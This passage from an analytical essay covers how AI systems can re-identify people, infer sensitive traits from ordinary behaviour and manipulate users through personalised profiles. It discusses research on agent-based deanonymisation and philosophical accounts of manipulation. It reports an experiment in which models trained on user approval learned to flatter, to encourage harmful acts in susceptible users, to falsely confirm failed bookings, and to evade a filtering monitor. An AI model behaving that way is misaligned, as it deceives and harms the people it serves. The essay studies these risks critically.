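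The detailed comparison of candidates accounted for most of the success in the LinkedIn test. Embeddings alone reached a recall of 4.4% at 99% precision, a tenth of the full system's recall. Having more candidate accounts gave limited protection, since recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55% as their number grew from 1,000 to 89,000.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is probably not hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

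A real attacker would also search for many people who aren't in the other dataset at all. The researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. At those odds, 90% precision allows about one false match for every million people without a match. The estimate is weak because the test included only 5,000 such people, too few to show that the rate is that low even with no false matches.

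### Does the attacker have anything to match against?

All three tests supplied a second set of profiles to match against. Without one, even a unique profile can remain anonymous, so an obvious objection is that most attackers won't have a second set.

A large test on real data gives this objection some support. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, including El Emam, tried to find 98,501 named people in a sample of these data, using public information about each person's job, education, hobbies and travel. They re-identified 0.094% of the people, or about 93, and Google staff confirmed the matches. Each match took three hours on average and cost about €105. The team also started from rare characteristics in the searches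 and tried to identify the people they described, but this yielded little.

These data, however, leave out much of what a deviation profile is designed to keep. Google removes the user identifiers that would link one person's searches. It also drops searches containing words or names that too few people have searched for, with a threshold of 50 signed-in users.

Even so, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, found that about 44% of the Irish search records were unique once they took the day, location, language and device into account. They also re-identified dozens of private individuals. Both findings are compatible with the 0.094% figure, since a small share of a whole population can be many people. The two teams disagree mainly about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a legal question.

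The risk was higher when a company kept each person's searches together. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under pseudonyms. Ko and colleagues chose 40 of these histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The researchers could confirm 10 of its identifications from public evidence. Because they had picked promising cases, this is weak evidence about the average user, but it shows that an agent can identify some people from a distinctive search history without being given a second dataset.

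If a user's recorded features appear nowhere else under her name, no one can identify her by matching them to a second dataset. Wanting longer answers than 95% of users do provides 4.3 bits of identifying information, but no public record lists people's preferred answer length. An employer's website or a local club's newsletter, however, may mention her profession, her town or her beekeeping. She also has little protection from people who know her, because a colleague who has heard about her beekeeping and her unusual taste in films already has the information a second dataset would supply.

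Attackers can increasingly use AI agents to build the second dataset on demand. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that used public sources to answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers. The agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. In an earlier experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an agent searched the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News accounts after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. It correctly named 67% of them and misidentified 7%, at $1–4 per profile. These were again people who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn.

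Language models may already have been trained on enough text by people who publish a lot to recognize their writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. It identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that were never made public, and named the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. But a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown authors. A distinctive style does little to identify someone if the model was not trained on their other writing.

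That protection can run out. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that data that seem anonymous on release can become identifiable later, as other information accumulates. A new pseudonym may not help. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has linked a record to a name, similar posts by that person under another pseudonym can be traced to the same name. Distinctive traits also tend to last. In the before-and-after test, the system could still match many users a year later.

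## Inferring sensitive traits from ordinary behaviour

The company that runs a chatbot usually knows whose profile it holds, so it has no need for re-identification. But it may not know her religion, her income or whether she is ill. *Attribute inference* means deducing a trait that a person has not stated from other things they wrote or did. One argument holds that this makes every deviation profile sensitive, however dull its entries:

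1. Sensitive traits leave statistical traces in ordinary behaviour.
2. A deviation profile concentrates those traces.
3. So anyone who holds the profile in effect holds the traits, whether or not anyone has computed them.

A trace is a habit that is more common among people with a trait than among other people. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users have a certain illness, and those users are three times as likely as others to write to it at 4 a.m. The odds that a given user has the illness start at 1 to 49. If she writes at 4 a.m., they triple to 3 to 49, which raises the probability from 2% to about 6%. Four independent habits of this strength, none of which would seem worth hiding, would bring the odds to 81 to 49, a probability of 62%. Real habits are correlated, so four of them would usually raise the probability by less.

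### Facebook likes

The classic evidence for such traces comes from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied the Facebook pages that 58,466 American volunteers had "liked", including pages for bands, products and slogans. They compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers, or 30 for traits with less data, and trained a regression to predict traits from these numbers. They then tested it on people it had not been trained on.

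The program distinguished Black from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and Christians from Muslims in 82%. It was least accurate at telling whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, scoring 60% when guessing would score 50%.

The 88% means that if the program compared a randomly picked gay man with a randomly picked straight man, it would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It does not mean that the program classified 88% of all men correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample had profiles that marked them as gay, so calling every man straight would have been right for 95.7% of them.

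Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the program relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. Some clues had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

Personality was harder to infer. Predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43 for openness to experience and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social media data and the five main personality traits. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. Many traits do show up in ordinary behaviour, but the link can be too weak to reveal much about one person.

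### Reddit posts

Kosinski and colleagues needed data from thousands of people who had disclosed a trait before their program could predict it in others. A language model doesn't need such a dataset, because it has already learned many of these correlations from its training text.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. One of their examples is a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

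GPT-4 was the best of the nine, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. By trait, its accuracy was:

| Trait | First guess right |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers didn't know these users' true traits, so they labelled the profiles by reading them and counted only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. The test therefore measured how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and it left out any trait those readers couldn't detect. The researchers had also chosen forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and they rated about a quarter of their labels as the easiest kind to find. These choices probably raised the scores. It is more certain that the models cost about a hundredth as much as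 human readers and took about a 240th of the time.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation toward the missing facts. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly companion whose hidden task was to find out a user's age, sex and place of residence. It guessed right 59% of the time against simulated users who were told not to reveal them.

### What newer tests find

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had the truth to compare with. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. Llama 3.3, an open model, removed the messages in which it found people stating their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed their traits from the rest. The percentages below follow from the published results for each group:

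| Trait | Model right | Always giving the commonest answer | Group the model recognised least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | Pakistanis, 53% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | Women, 50% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% | People aged 45 or over, 0% |

Even with months of conversation, the model was only ten percentage points more accurate at inferring gender than if it had answered "man" every time. Country was easier to infer, partly because the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese.

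The researchers also had the model guess more sensitive traits for 212 of the Indian participants. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference when it used ChatGPT histories. It scored 0.83 for religion when it used YouTube searches. High scores can mean little when most people belong to one group. If 80% of these participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India, always guessing "Hindu" would also score 0.71.

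Accuracy at inferring political views is easier to judge when there are two parties with equal groups, because guessing scores about 0.5. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to distinguish Republicans from Democrats using their posts on non-political subjects. It scored 0.69 on a debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about party affiliation than posts about sport, music or films. The Reddit users had all received approval in one of two partisan forums, and committed partisans are probably easier to identify than ordinary voters.

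AI systems may be able to infer sensitive traits even when people write nothing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a language model correctly identified Australians' preferred party 41.6% of the time from the adverts they had been shown, well above the baselines.

Evidence on health is more limited. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a model's first guess was right for 74.6% of the mental health attributes it inferred. But those conversations were already about mental health, so the result is weak evidence of what someone reveals by asking for recipes.

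Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may do much better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to one of three writers: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Random matching would get a third right. GPT-4o got 25% right and Claude Fable 5 got 94%.

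The task was harder than it sounds, because the 17-year-old wrote formally and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Even Claude Fable 5 came close to the 17-year-old's age in only 26% of trials when it didn't have the three labels to choose from. The three weakest models did no better than chance but reported 73–88% confidence on average, so a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Three texts are far too few to estimate how often models get ages wrong.

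### What makes inference succeed

In an *ablation study*, researchers vary one factor at a time to see how much each matters. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models on 525 synthetic conversations, looking at model size, amount of training text, number of layers, and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

Larger models generally inferred more than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did worse than several smaller models, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion did better than Qwen3 with 14 billion. Models with more training text or a longer context window tended to be more accurate, while the number of layers was less consistently related to accuracy.

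No single factor explained the results, and the associations do not establish causes. The newer models had more training text, longer context windows and better training methods, so the comparison could not separate their effects. The test also used single comments, which take up little of even a short context window. Gemma 4 graded the free-text answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. A company therefore can't conclude from its model's small size that its system is safe.

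The paper's own example combines strong and weak inferences. A writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area", pays 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea), and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The researchers infer that the writer is in Qatar and about 28 to 33 years old, which is reasonable. They also infer that the writer is a man, because men are supposedly more likely to stop for karak and snacks.

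### Do deviation profiles concentrate the traces?

Arithmetic gives this claim some support, at least for rare traits. Suppose late-night use is scored from 0 to 10, and people with the illness average 8 while everyone else averages 3. If 2% of users have the illness, the norm is 3.1. A typical user with the illness deviates from it by 4.9, and one without it by −0.1. The norm is so close to the majority's average that the trace appears almost entirely in the profiles of people with the illness. If half of all users had the illness, the norm would be 5.5 and both groups would deviate by 2.5, in opposite directions.

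The choice of norm can also hide signs of a sensitive trait, just as comparing a patent lawyer with other patent lawyers hid her taste for long answers. A company that compared each person with others of the same religion would remove much of what that person's habits reveal about their religion.

Subtracting a norm from a user's behaviour creates no new information about that user. Someone who has the user's full history and knows how other people behave can infer at least as much as someone who has only the profile. The profile reduces the effort needed, as it does in re-identification.

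That saving could be large, because a small part of a history often contains most of the evidence. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a system that infers traits and cites the posts it used. On the histories of 208 real Reddit users, with direct statements removed, it was right about age for 80.8% and about sex for 88.5%. It cited a median of about 3% of a user's posts. From those posts alone, a language model could infer the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts.

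Lee, Kim and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o did best on the debating site when it used only the 30% of texts it was most confident about. Neither study used a deviation profile, so this evidence is indirect. A profile keeps what is unusual, and unusual habits aren't always revealing. Keeping bees, for example, helps to single a person out but probably indicates little about her politics.

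### Is holding a profile the same as holding the traits?

A profile contains evidence about a trait but does not establish that the user has it. Raising the estimated probability that a user has an illness from 2% to 62% is a serious intrusion, but it still leaves a 38% chance that the user does not have it.

One objection to this argument is that the ability to infer sensitive traits harms nobody until someone uses it. People can guess a neighbour's income from his car, and most do nothing with the guess. The objection is true but incomplete, since nobody can lose a job over an illness that no one has inferred.

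But the reply has become less reassuring as inference has become cheaper. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer and assembles a profile from public sources. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts were correct. A curious landlord or former partner could afford that, and the person profiled would have no way of noticing.

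Language models also make such inferences without anyone asking for them, as with the income estimates that Holmov and colleagues found inside small models.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) report a more personal case in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. Their research assistant, MyScholarQA, tailors its reports to a user by writing a profile of her from scientific papers she selects. The profile includes a section on writing style. In one profile, the researchers found a remark that the user's papers contained "slightly awkward phrasing or non-standard terminology", which suggested that she might not be a native English speaker.

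The entry noted how a simulated user's writing differed from standard English, and the model then guessed that her first language was the cause, though nobody had asked about it. The researchers had constructed this user from papers with the same first author. Scientific papers usually have several authors, so the English may not have been hers. No real user saw the remark, and nothing like it came up in the researchers' interviews with 21 real users. It still shows that a developer can ask about something as harmless as writing style and receive a guess about someone's origins.

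### Why most flags for a rare trait are wrong

Suppose 2% of a million users have a trait, and a detector correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Have the trait | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 |

The detector flags 67,000 people, and only 27% of them have the trait. Its error rate is low, but people without the trait outnumber those with it 49 to 1. For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1.9% of people without the trait. If half of all users had the trait, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A test with equal groups, like the one on Republicans and Democrats, is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a rare trait.

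The same applies to the 88% figure for gay men on Facebook. If the program's scores for gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of straight men would correctly identify about half of gay men. With 4.3% of men gay, about 31% of the men it flagged would be gay.

A flag makes the trait about 13 times as likely, which is enough for an advertiser and may be enough for a suspicious relative, even though most flags are wrong and anyone flagged can plausibly deny having the trait. The 18,000 correct flags expose a trait that people may have kept secret for good reasons. The 49,000 wrong ones mislabel people who may never find out and would struggle to disprove the label.

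Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In a family that would punish an unmarried woman for being pregnant, vouchers for prenatal vitamins could put her in danger whether or not the prediction was correct. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) found in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that even in less dangerous settings, users objected to some inferences because they were wrong and to others because they were right.

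A model that infers sensitive traits is more likely to expose people who are typical of their group and to mislabel people who are unusual within it. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of their model's explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of being male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American, and contemporary interests as young. Asking about Linux therefore helps the model identify a man correctly but makes it more likely to mislabel a woman. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men.

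### Inference meant to protect

Some companies infer traits to protect people. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The company had announced the plan earlier, after lawsuits accused chatbots of contributing to teenagers' suicides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the signals include what time of day someone uses the account, how long it has existed, and the age the user entered. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT blocks content including sexual roleplay, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm.

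OpenAI does not appear to have published the system's error rates, so these numbers are only an illustration. If 10% of accounts belonged to minors and the system were as accurate as the detector above, it would correctly flag 90,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults in every million accounts. Two thirds of the flags would be right, a higher share than in the earlier example because being under 18 is much more common than the trait there. The system would still put those 45,000 adults in teen mode, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been placed in it.

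Those adults can appeal. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the user receives an email and a prompt to verify her age, and that the protections end once she has done so. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and may ask for a selfie. To correct a wrong guess, she therefore has to hand over more accurate data about herself than the guess contained. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" that is worth making.

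Appeals also correct only the errors that put adults in teen mode, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult has a reason to keep quiet. Those teenagers are likely to be the ones who behave least like their peers, such as the 17-year-old whose formal prose most models attributed to someone older. ChatGPT's system also uses other signals, but any system that compares people with a typical teenager will tend to miss the atypical ones. OpenAI could catch more of them by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but more adults would then have to submit selfies to prove their age.

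Detecting a mental health crisis is harder still, because crises are rarer. If one user in 1,000 were in crisis in a given week, the same detector would flag 900 of them per million users, along with almost 50,000 others. Fewer than 2% of the users it flagged would be in crisis. That error rate is acceptable if flagged users are only shown a helpline number, which does little harm to those who don't need it and reaches 900 who do. It would be disastrous if the police were sent to their homes.

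The flag is also a guess about someone's health, and if the company stores it, it adds a sensitive and almost certainly false entry to that person's profile. A generic model avoids this by offering a crisis line number to anyone who mentions suicide, without keeping a record of them. But it would miss people who never mention it, and for them a change from their usual behaviour may be the only sign.

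## When adapting to a user becomes manipulation

A system that detects a user's distress can show her a helpline number, or it can advertise to her while her judgement is poor. Both responses are personalised, but most people would call only the advertising manipulative. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about why it is manipulative, and their accounts are hard to apply when no human planned the influence.

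### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and deception using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She *persuades* them if she argues that summer shoppers stay out later, or offers overtime pay that they could turn down. She *coerces* them if she threatens to fire anyone who won't stay, because that leaves them no acceptable alternative. In both cases, they know what she is doing and decide accordingly. If she has no power to fire anyone, the threat is *deception*, which means causing someone to hold a false belief.

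Deception is one tool of *manipulation*, but a manipulator can also use the truth. Suppose the manager knows that a salesman still feels guilty about a sale he botched. She mentions the sale in passing just before asking who can stay late. Everything she says is true, but he may agree without realising why.

### Three accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and the more closely they target one person's weaknesses, the better the manipulation is likely to work.

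They compare two groups of friends and count only the second as manipulative. The first group openly tempts someone who shouldn't drink by parading martinis in front of her. The second secretly arranges for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. She stays sober, which she herself thinks best, but the second group has manipulated her because she knew nothing of their plan.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. He asks whether a cigarette packet with a graphic warning must also explain the psychology that makes the warning work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because smokers can roughly guess why the picture is there. They count an influence as hidden if it violates the ordinary assumptions people rely on.

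Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, reaches the opposite verdict on open temptation. He starts from ideals for three kinds of mental state:

- **Beliefs** should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her decision.
- **Desires** should match what she believes she has most reason to do.
- **Emotions** should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

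Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. Parading the martinis is manipulative because it is meant to give her a desire stronger than her own judgement supports. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that her employer may lay people off. Her worry may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

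In Noggle's account of manipulation, the ideals that count are the ones the influencer holds for the other person. Noggle compares this with lying, where someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not a liar. Likewise, an advertiser who believes his product deserves the excitement he stirs up is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something else wrong. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

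Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) focuses more on when the law should intervene. He builds on the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies will exploit consumers' predictable mistakes. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". For example, a shop might charge $9.99 because shoppers read it as closer to $9 than to $10. The shop only needs to know how shoppers typically read prices. Calo adds that digital companies can find, and even trigger, the weaknesses of one particular person. He imagines a doughnut shop that texts an obese man when he is least able to resist a snack.

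The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises a problem for both philosophical accounts. People commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent may give in without acquiring a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle widened his account in 2025 to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Whether pressure works that way is still disputed.

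### Four cases

The table applies the three accounts to four cases of personalisation.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Falling short of ideals (Noggle) | Market manipulation (Calo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor uses a pupil's known anxiety to calm her | Only if she couldn't guess what it was doing | No | No |
| A shop assistant offers a loan to an impulsive customer | Yes, unless it explains the timing | Yes, if the company thinks borrowing goes against her better judgement | Yes |
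| A clinic frames a health message to suit the reader's temperament | Arguably | Only if it exaggerates | No, if nobody profits |
| An assistant flatters only users who respond to flattery | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if it keeps customers paying |

Suppose an AI tutor's profile of a pupil shows that she is far more anxious about tests than most pupils, so the tutor starts her practice sessions with easy questions. If its designers think her fear is out of proportion, they are moving her toward what they consider an appropriate level of fear. Noggle calls this counselling, even when it works on feelings instead of reasons. But if she takes the easy questions as a sign of how hard the real test will be, the influence is hidden from her.

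*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) argues that manipulation harms people's autonomy, and that this harm is deeper than any financial loss. On this view, an AI tutor that starts with easy questions to calm a nervous student, without telling her why, could wrong her even if it helps her. The tutor could avoid this problem by explaining the easy questions to her at the start, which might calm her just as well.

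In the loan case, a customer buys on impulse late at night more often than other people do, so a shop's chatbot offers her credit at 1 a.m. She sees the offer but not the reason for its timing. In a similar example, Uber urged drivers to keep working by telling them they were close to an arbitrary earnings target. Susser and colleagues consider this open pressure, but they would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed those messages to drivers' unpaid bills.

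Calo asks how texting people an offer when they are most impulsive differs from putting sweets beside the till. One difference is that everybody in the queue passes the same sweets. If a chatbot told a user that it was offering her a loan because she tends to buy on impulse at this hour, the influence would no longer be hidden. It would still be temptation, though, so it could still count as manipulation on Noggle's account.

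The clinic wants patients to have their blood pressure checked. It sends worriers a letter about what an undetected problem could lead to, such as a stroke, and sends everyone else a letter about how quick the check is. Both letters are accurate. On Noggle's account, the clinic manipulates the worriers only if it tries to frighten them more than it thinks the risk warrants. The hidden-influence account is harder to apply, because patients can guess why a clinic mentions strokes but probably assume, wrongly, that everyone gets the same letter.

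Flattery may not count as manipulation under the definitions of Noggle or of Susser and colleagues, although it looks like the easiest case because false praise gives people false beliefs about their work. Both definitions require an intention, and perhaps nobody at the company wanted the assistant to flatter anyone. It may have learned to do so from users' ratings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses to this problem. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that such a system manipulates anyone, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who is careless about whether his method shows people any reason to do what he wants. This definition fits the flattery case best, since a company that trains an assistant on ratings without checking how the assistant earns them is careless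 in this way. The choice of definition matters in practice because EU law bans some manipulative AI.

### From profile to manipulation

If manipulation can arise without a human plan, then a company may only need a detailed profile and the wrong reward to produce it. The argument has four premises:

1. People differ in what moves them to act against their own judgement.
2. A deviation profile records these differences.
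3. A system rewarded for clicks, sales or approval will use them.
4. The person targeted cannot notice, because she cannot see how the system treats anyone else.

The first premise is true, but it may matter less than it seems. Susser and colleagues describe many biases as widespread and predictable, and a shop can exploit those without a profile of each customer. Some claims about people's weak moments also rest on doubtful psychology. Calo cites research suggesting that willpower runs down with use, but large replications later found little or no effect. A profile helps a manipulator only where people differ, as they clearly do in how they respond to gambling, debt or praise.

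A system can manipulate a user through a profile entry that is only correlated with a weakness, and in an experiment described below a favourite colour was enough. Mundane entries, like most of the ChatGPT notes that Garimella studied, therefore don't refute the second premise, even though a taste for long answers, for example, is not itself a weakness.

The best reason to doubt the third premise is companies' self-interest. Customers who regret a loan may complain or leave, so a company might earn more by rewarding its system for long-term satisfaction. But Hanson and Kysar argue that companies that refuse to exploit a bias may lose business to those that do. Which pressure is stronger depends on the market and on how soon customers discover their mistake. A company can also end up with a manipulative system without wanting one.

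### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

The main experimental evidence for the third premise comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They adjusted the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process.

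At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to gamble, drink or steal if they wanted encouragement. When a pharmacist wondered about selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever. In another task, a booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that their booking had succeeded.

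The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Each conversation included a short profile of the user's job, history and character traits, labelled as the AI's memory. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

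A short calculation shows why information about individual users matters so much here. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating if the user is susceptible and lowers it if she isn't, and let p be the probability that she is susceptible:

expected change in rating = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

A harmful reply increases expected reward only if p, the probability that the user is susceptible, is greater than loss / (gain + loss). If the gain and the loss are equal, p must be above 0.5. When 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell which ones, p is 0.02 for everyone, and training favours good advice for all. A profile entry that is 50 times as common among susceptible users as among other users would raise p to just over 0.5 for the people who have it, and training would then favour harmful replies to them.

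Williams and colleagues also varied what the model could learn about its users, half of whom were now susceptible. In one version, the profiles of the two groups differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the hint of gullibility had made it more careful at first. However, the researchers had made the correlation between colour and susceptibility perfect, which no real correlation would be.

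In another version, the model started with identical information about both groups, so it could distinguish them only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Deleting profiles would therefore make the targeting less accurate, protecting some susceptible users and exposing some of the others, but it would not make this kind of training safe.

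### What the safeguards did

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though it had been told that hiding an error from the user was deception.

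When researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This is a problem for Noggle's account, on which a sincere adviser with terrible ideals isn't a manipulator. But the same reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit, and when asked directly, the model said that recommending drug use was never excusable. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. It is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a system has manipulated someone.

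### How far the result carries over to real users

No real people took part, because collecting their ratings over many rounds would have been expensive and, with conversations like these, possibly unethical. The researchers chose the 2% figure and decided how susceptible users would rate each kind of reply, so the experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist but doesn't show how many there are. Real profiles would also rarely make gullibility so obvious. Llama 3 is now an old and small model, but the harmful behaviour also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

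Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. This supports the claim that training a model on real people's approval can make it flatter them. It is weak evidence that models target particular users, since the update flattered users in general.

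### Could the target notice?

The fourth premise is too strong. A user may find it odd that a chatbot approves of theft, even without knowing what it tells other people. Users can also compare replies with friends, and journalists can set up test accounts. But comparisons reveal targeting only if one of the accounts has the feature that triggers it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would have given good advice to a journalist whose account suggested an independent character. The standard tests failed to detect the targeting for a similar reason. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

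Noticing the manipulation may not be enough to protect the target. On Noggle's account, someone can know she is being tempted and still give in.

Although Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that detailed profiles could help a system manipulate people, the paper argues that a generic model also manipulates them by pushing everyone toward the majority's preferences. It is right that generic models aren't neutral, though it uses "manipulation" too broadly. A patent lawyer who gets shorter answers than she wants gets worse service, but nobody has used a weakness of hers to change her decision.

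Gârbacea proposes limiting what a system may personalise. Facts and safety information would stay the same for everyone, emotionally charged subjects would need safeguards, and developers could freely adapt style and tone. These limits would rule out much of what the trained models did, including the false booking confirmations. Their effect on flattery is less clear, because how warmly an assistant praises an ordinary draft is partly a matter of tone.

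## Psychographic targeting: the cases and the measured effects

*Psychographic targeting* means choosing or wording messages according to the recipient's estimated personality, values or emotional state. The best-known company to use it was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that closed in 2018. Regulators established how the company got its data and what it built, but they did not measure whether its messages changed anyone's vote. Measuring such an effect requires experiments, and researchers have since run many to test whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones.

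### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Cambridge Analytica worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher who had made the Facebook quiz app "thisisyourdigitallife". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described the project in 2019. The app asked users about their personality and collected the pages that they and their Facebook friends had liked. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica used these data to train an algorithm that produced personality scores, and matched the scores with US voter records.

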